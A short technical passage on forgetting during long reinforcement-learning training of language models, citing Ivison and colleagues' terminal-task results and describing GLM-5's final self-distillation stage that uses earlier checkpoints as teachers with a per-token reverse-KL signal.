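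Long training without a penalty has had mixed results. The 9-billion-parameter model that Ivison and colleagues trained on terminal tasks also improved at software repair, from 46.2% to 55.3%, and at competition mathematics with terminal access, from 72.2% to 93.3%. Both tasks benefit from skill with a terminal, so they are a weak test of forgetting. The *GLM-5* report says that training on one objective after another can progressively degrade abilities learned earlier.

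GLM-5's remedy is a final stage of distillation, in which the model learns from its own earlier versions. It answers prompts from the earlier stages of training, and the checkpoint saved at the end of the relevant stage acts as a teacher. In place of an advantage computed from rewards, each token receives

log( π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t) )

This equals the negative reverse KL divergence from the teacher at each step when averaged over the policy's own tokens. The last stage therefore applies a KL penalty with no opposing reward. Unlike the usual reference penalty, it doesn't pull the model back to its untrained state, because the teachers have already learned the skills the researchers want to keep. It also uses prompts from the tasks at risk, whereas an ordinary penalty measures divergence only on the prompts in the current training run.
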